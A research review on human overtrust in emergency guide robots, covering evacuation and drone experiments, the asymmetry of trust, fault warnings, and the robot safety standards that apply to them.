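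The results of the experiment by Wang and colleagues can be used to estimate how often people followed the robot's correct and wrong advice. The robot with the faulty camera was wrong about 16.7 percent of the time. Let *a* be the percentage of all decisions in which people followed correct advice and *b* the percentage in which they followed wrong advice. Without an explanation, *a* + *b* was 74.2. People decided correctly when they followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice, so *a* + (16.7 − *b*) was 71.9. This gives about 64.7 for *a* and 9.5 for *b*. Dividing *a* by the share of advice that was correct and *b* by the share that was wrong, and doing the same for the other groups, gives the following estimates.

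| What the faulty robot added to its verdict | Followed its correct advice | Followed its wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 57% |
| Its confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Its sensor readings | 91% | 34% |

The estimates are rough, because people who died searched some buildings again and may have met a different mix of correct and wrong advice. Even so, when the robot stated its confidence, people clearly followed wrong advice less (about half as often) and correct advice more. They also trusted the robot much more, so candor can raise trust without stopping people from rejecting bad advice. Varying the statements by building probably helped, because people could tell when to doubt the robot.

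The pothole experiment leaves it unclear whether people became more selective about relying on the drone or just more wary of it. The written warning greatly reduced reliance in the storm, when the drone was unreliable, but the good weather always came before the warning. To find out whether the warning also discouraged people from using a reliable drone, the researchers would have had to let the storm pass and see whether people went back to automatic inspection.

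Whether a general loss of reliance is harmful depends on how often the robot is right. The 2013 paper assigns a loss of 5 to searching for an exit alone and 20 to following a robot that fails. With these values, following a robot that is right five times in six has an expected loss of about 3.3, and a warning that made a random half of its followers search alone would raise the average loss to about 4.2. If the robot is right only half the time, following it has an expected loss of 10, and the same warning would lower the average to 7.5.

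A malfunction announcement is easier to get right than a confidence display. A robot would make the announcement only after detecting a serious fault, when everyone should stop following it, so people would not have to distinguish its good directions from its bad ones. A confidence display has to make people more willing to follow the robot at 95 percent and less willing at 60 percent. If "I am 60 percent sure that this exit is clear" mainly makes the robot sound honest, more people may follow it when they should be looking for another way out.

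## Whether trust is harder to lower than to raise

At Georgia Tech, five people followed a robot soon after hearing that it had broken down. In the virtual offices, a promise or an unfounded claim restored people's trust in a robot that had led them astray. These results suggest that trust in a robot is easier to raise than to lower. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, similarly conclude from the Georgia Tech fire that even explicit demonstrations of a robot's limits do not prevent overtrust. Researchers who study public attitudes to risk have long argued the opposite, that trust is easy to destroy and hard to create.

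### What the claim would have to mean

A fair test needs evidence of equal strength in both directions. Suppose a working robot is twice as likely as a faulty one to say "route checked", and a faulty robot is twice as likely as a working one to say "route not checked". Someone who weighs evidence correctly will double her odds that the robot works when she hears "route checked" and halve them when she hears "route not checked". If trust is harder to lower, "route checked" will multiply the odds that people follow the robot by more than "route not checked" divides them. For example, suppose half of people follow a robot that says nothing. Trust would be harder to lower if 70 percent followed after "route checked" and 40 percent after "route not checked". If 30 percent followed after "route not checked", the two effects would be equal.

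Trust that is harder to lower than to raise is different from trust that starts too high. An evacuee who is 95 percent sure that a robot is working puts the odds at 19 to 1. Under the losses assumed in the 2013 paper by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, she should stop following it once those odds fall below 3 to 1. To lower them that far, a signal must be more than six times as likely to come from a faulty robot as from a working one. She may therefore look stubborn when she follows the robot despite a weaker signal, even though she weighs good and bad evidence in the same way.

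Weak spoken warnings also wouldn't show that trust is harder to lower than to raise, because spoken reassurance may be just as weak. The people in Holbrook's drone experiments heard that their robot could make mistakes and still deferred to it. They may have started with too much trust or learned little from such a general warning, and neither explanation would show that trust is harder to lower.

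### Trust that breaks faster than it builds

The view that trust is easier to lower than to raise goes back to Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). In research on nuclear energy, Slovic found that negative events affected people's stated trust much more than positive ones, and called this the asymmetry principle. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) gave evidence that people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry mattered as well as the type of news, so established trust may survive some bad news.

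Research on robots shows similar patterns. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) reports on 222 people who watched videos of a robot arm clearing a table and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, with the largest drops when trust had been highest. The seven-point scale may partly explain this, since someone near the top has more room to go down than up.

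In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on tasks modeled on construction work. The robot's failures sharply reduced trust. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance, which restored 44 percent of the lost trust in the material delivery task and 38 percent in the information-gathering task.

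A failure is often stronger evidence than a success, so such results do not show that people give bad news too much weight. Suppose a person thinks a robot is either good and works 95 percent of the time, or bad and works half the time. A success is 1.9 times as likely from the good robot, and a failure is ten times as likely from the bad one. One failure should therefore outweigh three successes, even for someone with no bias. Slovic's principle compares single events, so it could be true even if people responded equally to good and bad evidence of the same strength, or were somewhat slow to accept the bad.

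In a master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) found that trust during a building task fell further after a human partner's mistake than after a robot's. This contradicts another proposal from researchers, that people expect machines to be perfect and punish their errors more harshly than human ones. After an apology, an explanation and a promise, trust in the robot returned to its starting level, while trust in the human did not. However, participants trusted the robot less to begin with, so there was less trust to lose and regain.

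### A delivery robot and two levels of trust

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimates of how trust rises and falls. In each of 60 trials, participants delivered medicine in a simulated hospital by either sending a robot on its own or steering it by remote control, and then did a counting task. The robot succeeded 75 percent of the time on its own. When it failed, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it was at fault.

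The researchers assumed that a person's trust is either high or low, and that it changes only in response to the latest trial. Since they could not observe trust directly, they used the Baum-Welch algorithm to infer it from the choices of 16 people. The algorithm starts with a guess at the probabilities. It calculates how likely each person's trust was to be high or low on each trial, uses the results to revise the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

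| What happened on the trial | Chance that low trust became high | Chance that high trust became low |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 0.21 | 0 |
| Robot failed, short explanation | 0 | 0.17 |
| Robot failed, long explanation | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Robot failed, apology and promise | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Robot failed, denial | 0 | 0.12 |
| Participant steered the robot | 0 | 0.86 |

After a failure, low trust stayed low at least 90 percent of the time, whatever the robot said. The long explanation was best at restoring trust, but in it the robot also said that staff had cleaned its camera or were fixing its power settings, which gave people a reason to expect better performance. High trust also stayed high after 67 to 88 percent of failures. The robot always gave some message after failing, so the experiment cannot show how a silent failure would have affected trust.

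If the four messages were equally common and half the deliveries were complex, these figures imply that a person with low trust had roughly an 8 percent chance of moving to high trust on any trial, and a person with high trust had roughly a 9 percent chance of moving to low. In this model, then, trust was about as easy to lower as to raise. The estimates come from only 16 people, and the 0.86 for steering the robot is especially uncertain because people with high trust rarely chose to steer.

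The "low trust" state was also milder than its name suggests. People in it still sent the robot out alone on 51 percent of simple deliveries and 46 percent of complex ones, compared with 100 and 91 percent in the high state. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so sending it alone earned 12.5 points on average, less than half the 30 points earned by steering it. Some people may have sent it anyway because steering was tedious, but if half of people still followed a guide robot against their own interest, its warning would mostly have failed.

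Mangalindan and colleagues also estimated a 94 percent chance that a participant began the main experiment with low trust. People do not always start by trusting a robot too much, although these participants had already seen some failures in five practice trials.

### The evacuation results side by side

The effect of a single error varied widely between the evacuation experiments. The table compares people who had seen the robot guide well with those who had seen it make a mistake. The figures for the virtual maze are the share of people in each group who chose the robot again.

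| Setting | After good guidance | After one error | Drop | Alternative to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual office (2015 timing study) | 71% | 24% | 47 points | Lit exit sign |
| Virtual maze (2017) | 97% | 52% | 45 points | Explicit choice to go alone |
| Virtual office with a crowd (2019) | 45% | 12% | 33 points | Crowd running the other way |
| Virtual office without a crowd (2019) | 75% | 60% | 15 points | None in view |
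| Staged fire at Georgia Tech (2016) | 100% | 100% | 0 points | Marked exit that few noticed |

Only 13 people saw the detour at Georgia Tech, so the difference between the two smallest drops may be due to chance, but the gap between the staged fire and the timing study is not.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that stress may explain it. They argue that people in danger may trust a robot more, partly because it lets them share responsibility for a bad outcome. But the Georgia Tech participants did not find the emergency very realistic. In the maze experiments, trust in the robot fell by 45 points after a failure when participants imagined that their survival was at stake, but by only 13 when they could lose part of a bonus. Imagining danger is not the same as feeling fear, but this result does not support the idea that higher stakes make people keep trusting a robot that has failed.

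The robot's physical presence is not a convincing explanation either. In Holbrook's drone experiment, a robot in the room influenced people about as much as its image on a screen, though the robot only gave advice and did not lead anyone.

People may also treat an emergency as a new task and disregard what the robot did before. At Georgia Tech, a robot's mistake on the way to a meeting deterred nobody from following it later, but four of six people did not follow a robot that made a mistake during the fire. The large drop in the maze fits this idea, because the robot failed at the same task it was about to repeat. The timing study does not fit, because its robot also made its mistake on the way to a meeting and still lost most of its followers.

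The best explanation is the 2019 study's suggestion that people abandon a robot when they notice another way out. It fits every row of the table, but finding an explanation that fits so few studies is easy.

The virtual offices also provide the strongest evidence that trust is harder to lower than to raise. In both the timing study and the office with a crowd, one unsupported statement from the robot seemed to undo the whole effect of a mistake people had watched it make, even though the statement should have counted for less than the mistake. But neither experiment included a statement meant to lower trust, which might have had just as large an effect.

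### How good service wears down a warning

A warning can work at first and then lose its effect. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an enjoyable outing and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the robot and call for help. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant chose outings throughout.

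Before the trip, half of the participants watched a video of the robot succeeding and half watched it fail. Separately, half read enthusiastic customer reviews and half read disappointed ones. On a scale of 0 to 10, trust at the start averaged 3.5 among those who saw the failure and 6.5 among those who saw the success. After one week of good service, the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. The reviews made a smaller difference at the start (4.7 against 5.3) and no significant difference a week later. Neither the video nor the reviews significantly affected how often people checked on the robot or how many cats died.

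Overall trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 over the three good weeks, while the number of checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. In the end, 64 of the 110 cats died. Ullrich and colleagues say that participants developed overtrust, but they acknowledge that some might call the design unfair, since anyone would come to trust a machine with that record. By the fourth week, participants had 21 days of evidence that the robot worked, and it made sense to give that more weight than one video.

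The same experiment shows how quickly trust can fall. Three weeks without a fault raised it by 2.8 points, and one week with three failures lowered it by 4.4, to 3.4. People who had read good reviews ended up trusting the robot least, at 3.0 compared with 3.9 for those who had read bad ones. But checks rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 in the last week. People who went on outings could not see that the robot was failing, so many of them probably lost trust only after the cat had died. They would have needed to learn of the fault while they could still act.

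### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

An engaging manner does not protect a robot from the effects of its errors. In Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues' *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026), 50 men talked and made decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact when talking to half of the men, and said the same words to the others without moving. After two sessions without errors, Pepper began interrupting people, making irrelevant remarks and giving illogical reasons for its advice.

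According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the robot lost more than half of its influence over people's decisions because of the errors. Accounts differ on how much expressiveness mattered. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel University reports that stated trust fell sharply for both versions, but that the decline affected people's behavior only with the expressive one. In an article for a general audience, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), the researchers write that errors reduced both trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. Expressiveness therefore probably made the errors more damaging, but it is unclear whether it did so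 by lowering trust further or by making behavior follow trust more closely.

Either way, people readily lowered their trust in a robot they had come to know. But they were choosing survival items for an imaginary desert island and ranking paintings, so they could ignore the robot's advice without consequences.

### Lowering trust on purpose

In their theory of trust calibration, de Visser and colleagues list 15 ways to repair trust and only six ways to dampen it. To dampen trust, a robot can warn that it may perform badly in the current conditions, express low confidence, add caveats, describe its limits, ask for help, or warn someone in time for them to take over. They also suggest showing people the robot's past performance or what a failure looks like.

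In this theory, the robot predicts when it is about to disappoint someone. If it predicts a failure and then fails, it has lowered expectations in time. If it predicts a failure and then succeeds, it has lowered expectations unnecessarily, and people may trust it less in the future. If it fails without having predicted it, it has to repair trust afterward. De Visser and colleagues did not test this theory with an experiment. They also predict that dampening will make trust more resilient when errors occur, but getting people to stop relying on the robot is a different goal.

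According to one theory, good experiences with a robot add up over time, so that a single mistake does less damage to trust. The evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite findings by Desai and others that early failures hurt trust much more than later ones, which fits the theory. But in their own data, trust fell furthest where it had been highest, and in the cat-feeding experiment the robot with the best reputation ended up the least trusted.

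Chen and colleagues also considered a robot that lowers trust by failing on purpose. Their robot arm could not speak, so it could not warn people. It cleared bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table while a person decided whether to step in. The team earned 3 points if the robot moved the glass safely, lost 9 if the robot broke it, and got nothing if the person moved it. Letting the robot move the glass was therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 75 percent.

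The researchers then supposed that the robot would drop the glass 90 percent of the time. They modeled trust as something the robot cannot see but can estimate from the person's actions, and calculated which sequence of actions would earn the most points. In the best sequence, the robot reaches for the can first. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot can go on to the glass. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fumbles the bottles, which loses almost no points, so that the person will step in when it reaches for the glass.

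In 10,000 simulated runs, this strategy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to keep trust as high as possible. The researchers did not test the strategy on people. After collecting the video ratings, they ran two experiments in which people worked with a robot that took their trust into account, but the robot always succeeded. The strategy also depends on people stepping in more when they trust the robot less. Adding trust to the model improved its predictions of people's choices only slightly, and a standard penalty for the extra parameters would cancel nearly all of the gain. But participants in the two later experiments did step in less as their trust rose.

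The needless detour in the guide-robot experiments closely resembles a deliberate, harmless failure. It deterred many people from following the robot in the virtual offices but nobody at Georgia Tech, so small mistakes before a fire would not reliably make people ignore a robot during one.

In most of these studies, errors lowered trust or reliance, while researchers mostly used words to raise trust. The cat-feeding experiment is one of the few that used both errors and words to lower it. Watching a video of the robot failing lowered trust at the start of the trip by three points, while reading bad reviews lowered it by only 0.6. But when the researchers measured trust right after the video and right after the reviews, the reviews had made at least as much difference, so their effect may have faded faster rather than been weaker. Okamura and Yamada's written warning, which appeared just after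 drone operators had made a risky choice, reduced reliance. Words can therefore reduce reliance without a visible failure, at least when they arrive in time and people have an easy alternative.

### A matched test

No study found so far compares equally strong signals for raising and lowering trust in a robot during an emergency. The general claim that trust in robots is harder to lower than to raise conflicts with much of the evidence, since people often lose trust quickly after a robot makes an error. The claim could still hold for what a robot says during an evacuation, where researchers have tested only messages meant to raise trust.

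A matched test could begin with practice runs in a virtual building, where half of the robots reach the exit. Robots that report "route check passed" would succeed four times in five, and those that report "route check failed" would fail four times in five, so the two messages would be equally strong evidence in opposite directions. A neutral message, "route check not run", would come equally often from good and bad robots. When the alarm sounded, each participant would receive one of the three messages at random while choosing an exit, and the researchers would include participants who missed the message in the analysis. Other groups could watch the robot succeed or fail at a task of known difficulty, so that the researchers could fairly compare the effects of messages and observed performance.

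The experiment would need about 420 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the asymmetry if 50 percent of people followed the robot after the neutral message, 75 percent after the good news and 40 percent after the bad. That many people could be tested online but not with real smoke. In a staged fire like the one at Georgia Tech, nearly everyone follows a silent robot, so good news could barely raise the share who follow. Researchers would first need to create a setting in which only about half of people follow the silent robot, perhaps by putting another exit in plain view.

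## How a guide robot could tell people to stop following it

An evacuee should follow a guide robot if its exit is more likely to get her out safely than the best alternative, after allowing for any delay. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the robot's exit is open and an 85 percent chance that the marked exit is. If the robot's exit is farther away and the extra time in smoke lowers her chance of getting out by ten percentage points, she should take the marked one. A warning from the robot is useful only if it changes which exit she should choose, and it becomes less useful the later it comes. Someone who has already followed the robot for 40 meters needs about half a minute to walk back, and that delay may make the robot's doubtful exit the better choice.

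### How much a warning is worth

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that in 5 percent of evacuations, a guide robot develops a fault that makes it misdirect people. It detects 80 percent of these faults and warns people. It also gives false alarms in either 10 percent or 1 percent of the evacuations in which it is working properly. In 10,000 evacuations, the results would be as follows.

| | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
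|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot gives a warning | 400 | 400 |
| Sound robot gives a warning | 950 | 95 |
| Faulty robot stays silent | 100 | 100 |
| Sound robot stays silent | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Chance of a fault after a warning | 30% | 81% |
| Chance of a fault after silence | 1.2% | 1.1% |

With a 10 percent false alarm rate, most warnings come from working robots because they far outnumber faulty ones, so following the robot after a warning may still be sensible. The 2013 paper assigns a loss of 20 to following a robot that fails and 5 to searching alone. With those values, following after a warning has an expected loss of 5.9, so searching alone is only slightly better. If smoke has hidden the signs and searching alone counts as a loss of 15, the evacuee should keep following. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, the expected loss from following is 16.2, and the evacuee should stop following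 in either case.

A robot that can warn people of its faults also looks safer when it stays silent, since the chance of a fault falls from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. That extra trust is justified only if the robot detects most of its faults. If it detected one in five, the chance of a fault after silence would still be about 4.5 percent, but people told that it reports its faults might trust it as much as a robot that detects most of them.

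The benefit also depends on what people do after a warning. The next table shows the average loss per evacuation if everyone follows the robot when it gives no warning and nobody follows it when it does. Walking to a nearby exit that the robot names counts as a loss of 1, and standing in the smoke counts as a loss of 15. If the robot never gave warnings, the average loss would be 1.0.

| What people do after a warning | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
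|---|---|---|
| Go to a nearby exit that the robot names | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Search for an exit alone | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Stay where they are | 2.23 | 0.94 |

On these figures, naming a usable exit helps more than cutting false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent. Frequent warnings that leave people standing in smoke are worse than no warnings. This is a realistic worry, because two of the six people in Georgia Tech's dark-room condition stayed beside the robot.

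### Faults that the robot cannot detect

A detection rate of 80 percent may be optimistic, because some of the most dangerous faults don't trigger the robot's own checks. If builders have walled up an exit since the robot received its map, the robot may locate itself accurately, plan a route that is valid on its map and drive smoothly up to the wall. Wagner acknowledges that closed hallways and exits are a problem for guide robots and recommends testing the robots every year, like other emergency equipment, but a yearly test won't reveal a corridor that closes a few months later.

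Extra checks help most if they fail independently. Two independent checks that each miss 20 percent of faults would together miss only 4 percent. If both rely on the same outdated map, they may miss the same faults, and together could still miss nearly 20 percent. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots that act on spoken or written requests, Quartey (2026) makes the general point that a robot's components may agree because they share a mistake. Quartey also cautions that a robot's internal belief scores are not automatically calibrated probabilities. For a guide robot, a sensor on the exit door would be a better check than a second program reading the same map.

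Error rates can also change in a fire. Suppose a robot gives false alarms in 1 percent of runs in clear air but in half of all runs in smoke, which disturbs its camera. If it still detects 80 percent of faults, the chance that a warning is correct drops from 81 percent to about 8 percent. Developers would therefore have to measure false alarms in smoke.

Even perfect fault detection would solve only part of the problem. Aroyo and colleagues write that people who overtrust a system either do not notice its errors or do not adjust their trust in response. Announcing a malfunction can alert people who have not noticed it, but it may not help people like those at Georgia Tech, who recognized the robot's detour as a mistake and followed it anyway.

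### Which uncertainty to report

A guide robot that says "I am 70 percent confident" might be unsure where it is, or it might know where it is but be unsure whether an exit is open. Quartey argues that a single confidence score can hide such differences, and that a robot should connect its uncertainty to a particular prediction and to the decision that depends on it. If the robot has lost its position, evacuees should disregard everything it indicates, but if it is unsure about only one exit, its directions to another may still be good.

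Other recent work makes similar distinctions between kinds of uncertainty. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) separates ambiguity in a person's command from the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings. To fill gaps in that view, the robot asks people whether it can get past particular objects, and its planner penalizes each question. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) also distinguishes vagueness, which arises when words such as "later" have no clear boundaries.

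In both papers, people give commands and the robot interprets them. In an evacuation the robot gives the directions, so its wording can confuse people. "There is a problem ahead" is ambiguous, because the problem could be the fire or the robot's route. "I may be unreliable" is vague about how unreliable the robot is. "My directions are wrong. Use the exit signs" is neither ambiguous nor vague, and takes about three seconds to say.

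### Ways to call people off

Researchers have tested few of the possible designs on a guide robot, and none as a response to the robot's own fault during an evacuation.

| Design | Closest test so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken or written warning | Written warning to operators of a simulated drone | People may not hear or read it |
| Lights off and arms lowered | None found | People may not know what it means |
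| Stopping | Immobile robot at Georgia Tech (5 people); stationary robots in a virtual corridor | Unclear meaning, and the robot may block the way |
| Pointing to the marked exit | Gestures by working robots | The robot needs to know where the exit is |
| Handing over to another robot | Teams of working robots, in simulation and in a building | The other robot may have the same fault |
| Handing over to a person | None found | Someone has to be available |
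| Hesitant movement | Animations of a robot arm (55 viewers) | It does not show people where to go |

A spoken warning can state the fault and name another way out, but an alarm may drown it out. *Assessment of Robot Guidance Modalities Conveying Instructions to Humans in Emergency Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2014) therefore focuses on visual signals. Its 192 participants understood robots with changeable signs and several arms in 75.8 percent of cases, compared with 18.0 percent for robots with fixed signs. The changeable signs mattered at close range, but only robots with several arms worked well from farther away. Wagner reports that in a follow-up, the results differed little whether people saw the robot in a simulation, on video or in person.

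These robots were giving directions, which arms can probably express more easily than "my directions are wrong." Even with the best design, people misunderstood about a quarter of the directions. A written warning would reach mainly the people closest to the robot, while those at the far end of a corridor would still see its arms, so the robot has to stop pointing when the warning appears.

Turning off the lights and lowering the arms would remove this contradiction. It is also the only design in the table that could work after a complete breakdown. Engineers could make the guidance lights depend on a continuous signal from the robot's self-check, so the lights go out if the self-check or the power fails. People who arrive later would see an inactive machine and probably look for the exit signs. People already following the robot might wait for it to start again, so they also need a spoken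 instruction.

Stopping without another signal is a poor warning. A motionless robot may be faulty, waiting for stragglers or blocked by a crowd. At Georgia Tech, four of five people apparently still followed the immobile robot's directions.

Pointing to the marked exit gives people an alternative, but a robot that has lost its position may point the wrong way again. Saying "Use the exit signs" is safer because the robot doesn't need to know where the signs are. Wagner warns that people may become confused if a robot sends them back the way they came. The robot could reduce the confusion by saying that its earlier directions were wrong.

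A team of robots offers some protection against a single breakdown, because evacuees may notice another robot's directions if the nearest one has failed. But if all the robots received the same outdated map, they would all make the same mistake. Wagner also suggests that emergency staff could take control of a robot remotely. A person watching through its camera might recognize a locked door that the software had missed, although one operator could not watch many robots closely at once.

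Whatever its design, the warning should reach both people who cannot see the robot and people who cannot hear it. One of Wagner's principles is that guide robots should communicate with as diverse a population as possible, using gestures, lights, signs and audio, and should not rely on English alone. This is especially important for warnings, because someone who understood the robot's arm gestures but not its spoken warning would keep following it after it malfunctioned.

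Researchers have also proposed ways to lower trust without a direct warning. A cue could appear only when someone relies too much on the robot, or the robot could make a harmless mistake on purpose. But these indirect methods are unnecessary when the robot has already detected a serious fault.

### Showing doubt through movement

A robot can also show uncertainty through movement. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, divided a robot arm's movement into motion toward or away from its target and motion around the target, as if to look from another side. They combined these with pauses and small tilts or shivers to create movements meant to look confident, curious, hesitant or fearful. The hesitant arm accelerated slowly toward an object, paused five times and backed away three times.

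Fifty-five people watched animations of all four movements and chose a description for each from six options.

| Intended impression | Viewers who chose it |
|---|---|
| Confident | 47 of 55 |
| Curious | 29 of 55 |
| Hesitant | 34 of 55 |
| Fearful | 38 of 55 |

Viewers chose the intended answer more often than any other for each of the four animations. They saw all four together, however, so they could have matched some by elimination. In a separate comparison, 54 of the 55 viewers thought an arm that backed away five times was more hesitant than one that backed away once.

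Bector and colleagues suggest that their model could also apply to wheeled robots, but they have not tested this. A hesitant guide robot would face problems that an arm does not. The five pauses alone took more than eight seconds, and backing up in a corridor could bring the robot into the people behind it. People might also mistake an unsure robot backing toward them for a working one, since a working robot in Nayyar and Wagner's 2019 simulation came closer to people who had not followed it.

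The viewers most often called the hesitant arm "confused," but they had no exit to choose. An evacuee who sees that the robot is confused still has to decide whether to wait, keep following or leave. Movement might help by drawing attention to a spoken warning, but it is a weak substitute for one.

Bector and colleagues left complete inactivity out of the experiment because they did not consider it a distinguishable way to express uncertainty. This is another reason not to rely on stopping alone.

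### A commanding robot or a candid one

In his 2021 review, Wagner proposes five principles for guide robots: do no harm, communicate with a diverse population, act as authority figures, attract attention while keeping interactions short, and evacuate as many people as quickly as the situation demands. None directly requires a robot to report its own faults. Wagner mainly uses "do no harm" as a condition for deployment. He argues that no robots would be better than robots that might increase the risk to evacuees, and that developers should not defend an untested robot as better than nothing.

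This condition reduces the conflict between authority and safety but cannot remove it. A robot that passed every test may still fail in a fire, and the more authority it has, the more people will follow it to the wrong place.

The argument for a commanding robot is that people often ignore alarms, and hearing a robot voice doubts would give them another reason to stay. Wagner considers it acceptable for a robot to demand that people leave, though probably not to threaten them. False alarms about the robot's guidance would also turn people away when that guidance is sound. In the example with 10 percent false alarms, this would happen in 950 evacuations, while the robot would protect people from bad guidance in 400.

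Supporters of a candid robot can reply that the two errors are not equally serious. If the robot names a nearby exit, the people in those 950 evacuations lose 1 each, while those in the other 400 lose 1 instead of 20. They can also argue that a robot with beacon lights and a forceful voice implies it knows the way. Aroyo and colleagues write that deception by robots can result from negligence as well as intent, and that designers should account for people's tendency to overestimate a robot's competence. A robot that kept its lights on after detecting a serious fault would deceive people in this sense.

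Wagner allows a robot to withhold some information. First responders might not mention the death of a relative if the news could stop someone from leaving, and Wagner thinks future robots might do the same. A defender of the commanding robot could argue that it may also withhold a suspected fault. The comparison fails for a serious fault, because an evacuee who isn't told about it keeps moving toward danger. It is more persuasive for a slight doubt, since any robot has some chance of being wrong, and if it always mentioned this, people might leave a guide that was probably right.

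The warning must also sound authoritative. During an alarm, "Stop. Do not follow me. Use the exit signs" is harder to ignore than "I might be mistaken." The order is candid and short, in keeping with Wagner's advice against long explanations. People may hesitate to obey a robot that has just admitted a fault, but they can check the exit signs for themselves.

The conflict therefore mostly concerns moderate chances of a fault, such as 30 percent. Developers should settle these cases in advance, because evacuees cannot do the calculation during a fire. If a failed route has a loss of 20, the robot should warn people when the chance of a fault exceeds the loss from their best alternative divided by 20. This threshold is 25 percent for an ordinary search and 75 percent where smoke hides the signs. Below the threshold, the robot would guide people with full authority, without signaling uncertainty.

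Where a marked exit is so close that the loss from using it is only 1, the threshold is 5 percent. This equals the example's chance of a fault before the robot has run any self-check, so people in such a building would gain nothing on average from following a robot that could not give warnings.

### Robots with no guiding role

Zhou and colleagues favor robots that keep out of the way during an evacuation rather than guide people, partly because people might follow a malfunctioning guide into danger. They had 56 people each escape alone along a virtual hotel corridor, walking past four robots. The corridor was 2.2 meters wide and, for half of the participants, had small niches in the walls. Each participant saw the robots behave in four ways and ranked the behaviors from best to worst.

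| What the robots did | Average rank (1 = best) |
|---|---|
| Pulled over to the walls or into niches | 1.29 |
| Drove out along the walls | 2.25 |
| Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Drove down the middle by the shortest path | 3.55 |

When the robots could use niches, people had about twice as much space at the closest point (1.66 meters, compared with 0.81 without niches). The researchers warn that several robots stopping in a narrow corridor would obstruct people. But the study measured how individuals experienced the robots, and the best behavior might be different in a crowd. It did not test whether anyone would treat a robot driving toward the exit as a guide. Robots that pull over are less likely to attract followers by accident.

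A robot that doesn't guide people never has to tell them to stop following it. People also wouldn't delay leaving because they expect it to come for them, which Wagner lists as a risk of guide robots. But it cannot redirect people from a blocked exit or persuade someone to leave their desk. This matters little in a hotel with short corridors and clear signs, but it could matter a lot in a high-rise where the nearest stairwell is full of smoke.

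The two approaches could be combined. A guide robot that detects a serious fault could tell people to use the exit signs, turn off its guidance lights and pull over to the nearest wall. Reaching the wall would require only working wheels and short-range sensors, so a robot with a useless map might still be able to do this. Participants liked robots that pulled over more than robots that stopped, but no one seems to have tested the whole sequence.

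### What safety standards cover

Safety standards address the risk that a robot will get lost, but it is less clear whether any of them requires a guide robot to tell its followers. ISO 13482 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2014) has separate sections on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and from localization and navigation errors. A manufacturer could reduce both hazards without warning anyone, for example by making the robot stop. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which reached the final draft stage, is due to replace the 2014 standard and covers robots for personal and commercial use.

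The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has a section on warning devices, but a device that alerts an operator or a maintenance worker might not reach an evacuee. Bector and colleagues point out that the requirements for industrial robots in ISO 10218-2:2025 on speed, distance and contact force do not specify how a robot should communicate its confidence to people nearby.

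We found no rule written specifically for guide robots that develop a fault during an evacuation. Manufacturers may still have a duty to make sure a faulty robot warns people, since local fire codes or general rules on warnings could apply.
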